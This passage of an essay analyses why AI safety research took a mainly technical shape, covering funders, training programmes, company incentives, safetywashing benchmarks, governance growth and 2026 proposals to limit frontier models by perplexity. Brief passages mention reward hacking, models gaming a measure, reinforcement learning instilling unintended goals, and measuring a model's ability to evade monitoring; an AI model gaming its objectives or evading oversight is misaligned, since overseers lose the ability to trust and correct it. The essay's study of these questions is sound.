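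When people recruit others like themselves, a technical majority keeps its share of the field and its numerical lead grows. Suppose a field has 80 engineers and 20 social scientists, and each of them recruits two people with the same background. The field now has 240 engineers and 60 social scientists. Engineers still make up 80 per cent of it, but they outnumber the social scientists by 180 instead of 60. The majority itself goes back to earlier choices, such as MIRI's mathematics workshops and the experiments in *Concrete Problems*.

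Career advice has a similar effect even when the adviser is impartial. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, recommends both technical safety research and AI policy, and asks readers which suits their skills. This is sensible advice for each reader, but if most readers are computing students, most will conclude that technical research suits them.

Some training programmes select people for technical work more directly. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment, according to the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. It is unlikely to produce labour economists. A larger programme, MATS, places newcomers with experienced researchers. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer's *The perils of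 AI safety’s insularity* reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

When places are that scarce, organisers need a way to compare applicants. A programming test has right answers and is quick to mark, whereas judgement about institutions takes longer to assess, and assessors may disagree about it. This probably gives technical applicants an advantage, although nobody appears to have measured it. Governance has its own programmes too. Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) about $2.5 million over two years, partly to develop a "talent pipeline" for people entering governance research.

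### What the largest funder paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists were interested. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, in those years it mainly supported talent pipelines and new research centres, and gave them a lot of freedom to explore different approaches. Such freedom doesn't correct a technical agenda, even though it doesn't impose one, because researchers who can choose their own work usually do what they know how to do.

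By the end of 2024, Coefficient Giving had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12 per cent of the $2.8 billion it had given away in total, according to an outside analysis quoted by Longterm Wiki. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

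None of these totals separates technical work from governance. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about $400 million for 2025 from two of the funder's public grant lists. The extra $49 million is not the governance budget, because the two figures cover different things. Field-building grants are just as hard to divide, because they fund both engineers and policy researchers. Individual grants are easier to classify, and a few show the range.

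| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2020 class | $2.3 million | Support for doctoral students in AI |
| GovAI, after 2020 | $2.5 million over two years | Governance research and training |
| ARENA, 2025 | $1.0 million | Training in machine-learning engineering |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | $28.7 million over three years | Mostly a larger technical research team, plus a governance team |
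| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025 | $11.5 million over two years | General support for a policy think tank |

The first amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020), and the last two come from the grant texts in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. FAR.AI receives about $9.6 million per year and the think tank about $5.8 million. This funder did not pay only for engineering, though five grants from a long list are too few to describe its funding as a whole.

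Open Philanthropy's criteria may still have favoured technical applicants in a less obvious way. The funder divided its AI grants into alignment and governance, defining governance as the norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect how AI turns out. It described its technical priorities first, and didn't explain its governance priorities at any length until 2020, five years after it started (Open Philanthropy). Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved there from MIRI, wrote the explanation.

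In *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser noted that relatively few people in AI governance shared the funder's focus on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He found their reasons understandable, namely that the issues were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and might be impossible to forecast or act on until later.

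The same focus excludes more lawyers than programmers. A machine-learning researcher can study reward hacking in today's systems and produce something useful for transformative AI without thinking about transformative AI at all, whereas a lawyer who drafts rules for today's hiring software may produce nothing that applies to it. The lawyer has to adopt the funder's view of the future before the work qualifies. Muehlhauser applied the criterion flexibly and also credited governance work by people with quite different motives. But a funder that has trouble finding suitable applicants in governance is likely to give more of its money to technical research.

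Other donors have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists liability laws, speed limits, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. His fund gave about $35 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave. By 2026 the larger funders had widened their criteria. Coefficient Giving had run a call for governance projects in six subject areas (Longterm Wiki), and *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* invited applications from economists. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* named both technical safety and governance as the new fund's main focus.

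### What companies gain

Companies had a commercial reason to like one kind of safety research. The comparison method that Amodei described in 2017 became a standard way to train chatbots, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. When people choose between two answers, A and B, a second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

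If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. A two-point lead raises this to about 88 per cent. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores.

Training models with human feedback served alignment research, but it also made a much better product. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. A company that pays for research on liability law gets no comparable benefit, and the research might end up costing it money.

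In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson wrote that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting "trust and safety" teams, which deal with problems such as harassment and fraud. Those teams mostly prevent losses to people outside the companies. This pattern of spending and cuts is what one would expect if companies choose safety work by its value to them, though the cuts could have had other causes.

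When OpenAI announced its "superalignment" team in July 2023, it assigned the technical part of the danger to that team and acknowledged that there were other parts, although the announcement is often treated as a pure example of the technical framing. OpenAI wrote that people needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs" to control machines much cleverer than themselves. It set itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The announcement also called for new institutions of governance, mentioned bias and economic disruption as matters for other work at the company, and acknowledged related "sociotechnical problems", but it gave figures only for the technical work.

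OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, less than a year after it was formed, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. If he was right, the company's interests favoured technical safety work only as long as it didn't compete with products for the same chips. Commercial interest would then explain some technical research, such as learning from human feedback, but would have hindered the rest.

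Critics call it safetywashing when a company presents ordinary improvements in its models as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how easily this could happen. They combined dozens of models' scores on tests of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning, into a single score for each model. Then they calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

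Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general ability, including scores on a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On such tests, a developer who only makes a model bigger will usually see its "safety" improve, even if nobody has worked on safety. Not every benchmark followed this pattern, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically with ability.

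The correlation undermines such scores as evidence that a company has given safety any priority, but it does not show that anyone meant to mislead. Companies can fairly answer that a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for many purposes, and that users benefit whichever team deserves the credit.

Profit only partly explains why the technical framing lasted. Émile Torres, a philosopher who worked on AI safety before becoming one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that profit was at most half of the explanation, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken up ideas about superintelligence before there was any money in it. Torres meant this as a criticism of those ideas, but it also supports the companies' claim that they do alignment research because they think the danger is real.

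### Society as a topic for machine learning

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is good evidence that technical researchers noticed the role of institutions, though critics sometimes assume they did not. Of its four authors, one worked at Google and another at OpenAI, and two, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. The introduction uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing took shortcuts to keep up with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes killed 346 people. *Unsolved Problems* adds that strict regulation usually comes only after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or fear of foreign rivals can block it.

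Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that the world needs a stronger safety research community. They argue that researchers could build safety in early, when it is cheapest, and that regulators could set higher standards if solutions already existed. This argument is reasonable where no solution exists yet, but it fits Boeing less well. A company that takes a shortcut has a longer route available, and by Hendrycks and colleagues' own account, Boeing lacked enough reason to take it.

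The discussion of alignment has the same structure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that powerful systems may get their goals from companies that do not serve the public interest, and recall firms that lied about cigarettes, invaded people's privacy and cut corners on safety. They add that even if companies had to pay for all the harm they cause, the economy as a whole would still pursue wealth, which beyond some point stops making people happier. After one paragraph on these societal issues, they suppose them "resolved" and devote the rest of the chapter to four technical problems.

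Their largest step beyond *Concrete Problems* was a new category called systemic safety, which covers dangers in the setting where people use a system. Their example is nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstandings and political turmoil. Improving the weapons would not have removed that danger. Dobbe makes almost the same argument, drawing on the field of system safety.

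The proposed research, however, applies machine learning to the setting. Some systems would detect intruders and repair insecure software. Others would help political and military leaders forecast events. Researchers could test a forecasting model by giving it only the information available before a past crisis and checking whether it predicted what came next. Hendrycks and colleagues saw that leaders might rely too much on such a tool or take more risks because of it.

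Better forecasts would help a leader who wants to avoid a war and has misread the other side, but they would do little about a leader who expects to gain from the risk or an adviser who suppresses bad news to keep a job. Dealing with those people would require changing the rules they work under. Hendrycks and colleagues call policy and governance integral to safe deployment and concede that "techno-solutionism has limitations", but they leave policy and governance work to others, much as Amodei and colleagues had done. The technical agenda grew by treating parts of society as problems that machine-learning researchers could study.

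In their section on monitoring, they drew on studies of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, organisations whose crews avoid disasters unusually well, and called for detectors that warn human operators of anomalies without wearing them out with false alarms. They also suggested that research on auditing tools for regulators could become part of systemic safety. Such a tool would be a technical product with an institutional use, provided the regulator has the power to act on what it finds.

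### Stated motives and inferred ones

Two of the five explanations rest on what people wrote about their own reasons. Researchers said they chose problems other scientists would respect, and Hendrycks and colleagues said they wrote for readers with technical skills. Open Philanthropy also published its focus on transformative AI, but the claim that this focus disadvantaged lawyers is inferred from how the two kinds of work differ. The training programmes exist and the recruits' backgrounds are known, but nobody has shown how many recruits would have chosen policy if offered an equally good start there. For companies, the commercial benefit of human feedback is well established, but the claim that it determined which safety research they funded is an inference. Leike's complaint, the closest thing to testimony from inside a company, concerns technical research that the company neglected.

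Credibility and training together best explain why the technical framing lasted after 2016. Both mattered before the large grants and before there were chatbots to sell. They also reinforce each other, because people with technical training write papers that their colleagues respect, and those papers attract more people with the same training. Money and commercial interest then greatly expanded this technical work. The inherited belief that the first advanced AI would be decisive seems the weakest explanation, because so many people did the work without holding it, though it may best explain why donors cared about AI at all.

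The explanations are hard to separate because the same few people are involved in several of them. Muehlhauser led MIRI's turn to mathematics and later helped choose governance grants. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship when he wrote *Unsolved Problems*, and later co-wrote the study on safetywashing. Amodei argued for experiments in 2016 and now runs a company that sells AI systems. A case where one factor changed and the others stayed fixed would be more informative than these careers, and the funders' recent welcome to governance and economics comes closest. If the share of societal research rises quickly now that funders will pay for it, their earlier criteria mattered more than can be proved from the record so far.

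## How did governance work grow beside the technical programme?

Researchers were working on AI and institutions long before the large funders began to invite economists. In 2017 a group at FHI began studying the politics of AI, which Bostrom's circle had until then treated as one part of its strategic research. By 2025 governance and advocacy employed almost as many people as technical safety research, according to the best available count. Whether AI safety was still "mainly technical" by then depends on what people mean by the phrase. Governance work changed how the field defined its problem before it changed where people worked, and it has had the least effect on whose judgement carries authority.

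### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led the Oxford group, which became GovAI. In August 2018 he published a research agenda for the new field. He described the field's central problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI for good. The dangers he listed included lost jobs, inequality, a world market controlled by a few firms, stronger totalitarian governments, sudden shifts in national power, and a race in which developers sacrifice safety and other values. Faulty objective functions played little part in his list.

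Dafoe divided the work into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI might be able to do, how soon, and how much computing power and talent it needs. The second, AI politics, covers how governments, firms, researchers and the public are likely to compete or cooperate. The third, ideal governance, covers which institutions people should want if they could agree on any. A political scientist following this agenda would still have to know a lot about machine learning, since a treaty that limits computing power is useless if developers can soon do without that power.

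He also distinguished AI safety from AI governance. As he used the terms, safety concerned how to build AI, while governance concerned the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. He thought that each needed the other. The division gave governance researchers a name and a programme, but it meant that "safety" referred to the engineers' work. People who search for papers on "AI safety" now find a technical field, partly because those who studied institutions published under a different heading.

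### Harm without an accident or a culprit

In February 2019 Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a colleague at the Oxford group, wrote in Lawfare that policy-makers usually sorted the risks of AI into accidents and deliberate misuse. Dafoe and Zwetsloot objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to policies that change only that step. They proposed a further category, structural risk, for the harm that a technology does by changing the situation in which people and states make decisions.

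They used nuclear deterrence as an example. A nuclear state is fairly safe from attack as long as its enemies expect some of its weapons to survive a first strike. Suppose that it hides ten missile launchers, and that an enemy with satellites and image-recognition software can find and destroy each of them with probability *p*. If every attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one launcher survives is

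1 − *p*^10

These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the situation can change. At *p* = 0.5 the state has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a launcher. At *p* = 0.9 the chance falls to about 65 per cent, and at *p* = 0.99 to less than 10 per cent. The state's leaders then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before they lose the ability to, or to hand the decision to a computer that reacts faster than they can.

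The danger in this example comes from how well the software works, so an engineer who makes it more reliable raises *p*. Nobody has misused the software. It also hasn't had an accident in the sense Amodei and colleagues used in *Concrete Problems*, because its designers chose the right objective, checked the results and trained it well. The two states could reduce the danger with a crisis hotline or an agreement not to track each other's launchers. They could also build launchers that are harder to find, so some remedies for a structural risk are technical.

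The category's weakness is its breadth. Almost every useful technology changes somebody's incentives, and the label "structure" doesn't identify anyone who ought to act. The category also overlaps with the older ones. In the first section's example, rivalry made the software company cut its trial period, which made an ordinary accident more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted this overlap. They wanted policy-makers to look further back along the chain of causes for any kind of harm.

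By 2019, researchers at Bostrom's institute had published a definition of AI risk that did not require a defective system. From then on, "mainly technical" no longer described how the whole field defined its problem. It was still a fair description of many technical papers, including *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which two years later discussed a similar nuclear danger and proposed machine-learning tools to deal with it.

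FHI closed in April 2024. It blamed growing administrative obstacles within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020. Dafoe's governance group survived because it had left the university in 2021 and become an independent non-profit. In 2014 MIRI had planned to leave most strategic research to FHI. That division of labour would have failed in 2024 if the governance group had not already left.

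### How many people work on each side?

The most detailed count comes from Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He measured staff in full-time equivalents, where two half-time workers count as one, and compared the result with his 2022 estimate.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 600 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Technical share | 75% | 55% |

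McAleese searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool. He then used each one's staff page, LinkedIn entries and publications to make what he called an intuitive guess at how many people worked on AI safety. This method misses people who do relevant work elsewhere, such as a computer science professor who splits her time between alignment and other research. Some of his figures are also doubtful. He lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, although someone who works there put the number at 18. He lists 25 people on the governance side at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, of whom perhaps a quarter work on advanced AI.

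Governance work has probably grown less since 2022 than the table suggests. The 2025 list includes 115 people at five organisations that existed by 2019: GovAI, the Leverhulme Centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York. McAleese estimated only 100 people for the whole non-technical side in 2022. Some of these organisations may have grown quickly, but the earlier estimate must also have left people out or used a narrower definition.

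Figures for earlier years are less accurate because the 2025 model gives each organisation its present size from its founding onwards. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010. A reader who knew the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people worldwide were then working on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

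Organisations' founding dates are more reliable, and they show a late surge. Of the 489 people in the published table of non-technical organisations, 195 work at ones founded in 2023 or later. The largest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator in Brussels, with 50. Some of the growth therefore came from governments responding to ChatGPT rather than from safety researchers changing their priorities. Academic interest grew as well. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300, though some of them may have changed only their label.

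The technical share also depends on who counts as working on AI safety. Excluding the European AI Office, AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and three-quarters of the Leverhulme Centre raises it from 55 to about 60 per cent. The count mostly leaves out the large social-science literature on AI policy, and if that were included, technical researchers might not be a majority. On any of these definitions, "mainly technical" overstates how technical the workforce was in 2025. The description was more accurate before 2023, and it may still be true of funding, which the headcount doesn't measure.

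### MIRI turns to politics

In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority", and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the new strategy. Because of this change of direction, MIRI appears twice in McAleese's tables, as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation founded in the same year.

MIRI now had three objectives. In policy, it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. In communications, it wanted to explain the danger to a broad public, mainly to support the policy objective. The third objective was research, which Bourgon expected to have a lower priority than the other two.

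MIRI's reasons were partly technical. Bourgon wrote that the alignment field, including MIRI's own work, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In 2017 MIRI had moved from its mathematical programme of 2013 to a research push that involved more engineering, and by the end of 2020 its leaders considered that push largely a failure too. MIRI would keep funding some alignment research, but it doubted that the research could succeed unless political action gave researchers more time.

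The other reason was that people outside the field had started to listen. Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the most-read piece on the magazine's site for a week. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Gretta Duleba, who managed communications at MIRI, wrote that the public had turned out to be far more receptive than the organisation expected. Its staff had given too much weight to their repeated failures to persuade people in technology.

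In 2010 Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had set aside global restriction of AI in a single sentence. Fourteen years later MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it now thought the same of every other option and rated politics the best of them. Its account of the danger had hardly changed. It still believed that nobody knew how to give a superhuman machine safe goals, but it now proposed a political remedy for this technical problem. Surveys that sort people into a "technical" and a "societal" camp can miss that someone may see the cause as technical and still favour a political remedy.

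MIRI was also not well equipped for the work. As a tax-exempt charity, it could spend only part of its budget on influencing legislation, and its leaders said talking directly to policy-makers was far outside their expertise. One colleague dissented in a note to the January announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and that it should do more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. Comparative advantage had been a reason to do mathematics in 2013, and it was still a reason to do research. MIRI took up the work anyway because it no longer believed the research would be finished in time.

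### Company leaders ask for limits

By late 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were also asking for societal remedies. *Concrete Problems*, which Dario Amodei co-wrote in 2016, had about a line on policy. In September 2026, as head of Anthropic, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for developers to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, so that work on risk could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

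Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for legislation. It rests on five principles:

- Companies have to assess the risks of their models.
- Their models undergo testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit prevents full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without people in charge.
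- Government and industry pace the frontier, which means holding back the most capable models while safety work catches up.

In 2006 Yudkowsky wanted to make a self-improving machine safe by designing its goals correctly in advance. Amodei now also wanted a law to limit the speed of self-improvement. He wrote that the risks of AI depend on the people who build it "and the societies that govern it".

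Amodei's outline includes measures that early safety researchers had rarely discussed in detail. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should be able to set stricter rules than federal law, and that a company that obeys the federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. Amodei did not think liability would be enough by itself. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with him on both points but thought he asserted without argument that careful companies could make the risks very small.

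That assumption separates Amodei from MIRI. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop it first and the benefits are great. He also relies on a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. This is a societal remedy too, though it works through the market. It requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the field, and Amodei admits that a company which stays ahead also speeds up the field.

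On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for continuing to build more capable AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the companies would agree on these limits together and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

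### A limit measured in perplexity

An agreed limit needs something to measure. Earlier in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Before a model learns to answer questions it goes through pretraining, in which it reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next. Its pretraining loss is

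*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. It was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a concrete milestone. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the process. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him admitting that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, which he thought was justified because shared safety measures were so urgent.

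The promise to stay within a limit is an institutional remedy, but both the limit and the condition for changing it are technical. Machine-learning researchers would measure the perplexity, and progress in interpreting and monitoring models would permit the next step. A different agreement might have made the next step depend on whether courts could handle claims for damage, or whether workers could find other work. The choice is partly practical, because an inspector can check a number more easily than a society's readiness. But the number still has to track the danger, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, doubted that perplexity did so well enough.

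Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

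His second objection was that companies could evade the limit by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could do almost anything without ever using the letter Z. But if it gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite as soon as one appears in the test, and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but it is harder to tell whether a company is cheating when it trains a model to predict several words at a time, because that might be an honest improvement.

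Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models goals that people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit might therefore make each new model more dangerous for its level of ability. Like the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*, companies would satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose.

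In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to Anthropic's related concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, call the result an overhang. If the limit ended or one company broke it, these unused discoveries could bring capabilities back to roughly where they would have been anyway. Larsen and colleagues also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

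They nevertheless supported the proposal, because even a limit with loopholes would slow development for a while, and companies could amend it once they had accepted that a shared limit should exist. This seems right, as long as the first version does not satisfy politicians so much that nobody works on a second. Pachocki had listed the neglect of later training as one weakness of his idea and had written of "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagreed less than the exchange might suggest.

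Kaplan wanted to add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed in September that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Two of these describe the organisation as much as the model. For instance, an outsider who learned that a company was moving computing power away from safety research would know something about its priorities that no measurement of its models could show.

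### Who would set the limit?

A better yardstick would still leave open the question of who may use it. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also gain from a rule that preserves the current order.

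Pachocki's proposal was open to this criticism because it asked developers to bind themselves. Larsen and colleagues noted that he had not specified an adjudicator, and they made their support conditional on a reasonable third party filling that role. Amodei's proposal for legislation went further, since a legislature can impose rules on unwilling companies. But in the autumn of 2026 the companies' heads and chief scientists were still deciding which questions were discussed. They proposed the limits, published the data and argued in public about the formula, while others mostly responded.

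Authority had therefore shifted less than the definition of the problem or the distribution of people had. It had shifted somewhat, because the European AI Office could apply laws that no company had written, and even a voluntary evaluator with an employee's access could see things a company might prefer to keep private. Ordinary liability law, the oldest part of Amodei's outline, might move the most authority out of the industry. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care doesn't need the developer to agree to any standard, although she will probably have to rely on machine-learning researchers as expert witnesses.

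## Who gets to take part when AI risk is treated as technical?

When a court hears a case about an AI accident, machine-learning researchers are obvious people to call as witnesses. Critics of the technical framing worry about something broader. They argue that if people define AI risk as a fault in a model, anyone who cannot work on models gradually loses a say in what to do about it, even if nobody means to exclude them. Their argument has five steps:

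1. People define the risk as a design error.
2. Experiments on models become the evidence that counts.
3. Those experiments require skill in machine learning, computing power and access to models.
4. The results circulate in a few conferences and online forums, where researchers get to know one another.
5. Governments that need advice ask people from those circles.

In the example of the deleted dental records, the receptionist knows how often old patients come back. But her knowledge is not an experimental result, she has no model to test it on, and officials are unlikely to come across her name.

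None of the steps has to be very selective for the overall effect to be large. Suppose that an engineer has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the last four steps, and a sociologist has a 50 per cent chance. With these invented numbers, the chances of getting through all four are

engineer: 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

sociologist: 0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

so the engineer is more than six times as likely to end up advising a minister. A reform that gives the sociologist the engineer's chances at one step raises her overall chance only to 0.10. In reality the steps are not independent, because one good contact can take somebody past several of them at once.

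### Experiments and the means to run them

*Concrete Problems* appealed to sceptics with problems they could test by experiment, and a comparison of published papers suggests that other kinds of evidence remained rare in safety research. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 on AI ethics, the research community concerned with fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and labelled the risks and remedies. Ethics researchers frequently used participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or assess it, but safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers worked most often on making models robust against unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks.

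The two collections are not quite comparable. The ethics collection contains all the papers from two conferences, while the safety papers come from an earlier review and from laboratories and individuals that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected, because no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety. They also left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", where participatory methods would be most likely to appear. Their result shows what well-known safety groups usually count as research, but not that those groups would ignore the receptionist if somebody brought her to them.

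Celia Ford reported in Transformer on 4 December 2025 that training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told her that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that some feel their work is less relevant without access to them. Ford found that some company employees have little more access than academics, so the belief is partly mistaken, but it still affects where people choose to work.

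These costs keep out many engineers too. A computer scientist at a small university may be no better placed than a sociologist to study a company's newest model. Money and employment therefore determine access at least as much as academic discipline does. However, researchers can run many safety tests on models that companies have already released, without training new ones.

Employees also give up some control over what they publish, so the people with the best access to evidence may be the least free to report it. A former OpenAI researcher described to Ford an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass review.

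### Forums, friends and slow journals

Safety researchers have practical reasons for avoiding academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review has also deteriorated. So many overworked reviewers passed papers to ChatGPT that ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, condemned the practice.

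Other reasons are more social. In 2023 Krueger listed the explanations he had heard from safety researchers outside universities. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, or that everyone was too busy and nobody wanted to write one.

Many publish instead on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Discussion there is quick and detailed, but newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, and suggest posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Ford that taking on somebody he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

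Insularity in AI safety also harms the science. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering their methods. The newcomers work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and they seldom take part in natural language processing conferences. Both groups are engineers, so insularity is a separate problem from the technical framing.

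Frazier (2024) argues in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the charge of insularity is exaggerated. He describes a community whose members live around the world, range from computer scientists to law professors, and have very different financial interests in AI. Some of his examples are weak because they include philosophers and biologists who share the community's doubts but may never have considered themselves members. The growth of governance work is better evidence for his view, though a field with many disciplines can still rely on a small circle of friends to decide whose work to read.

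### What co-author links can measure

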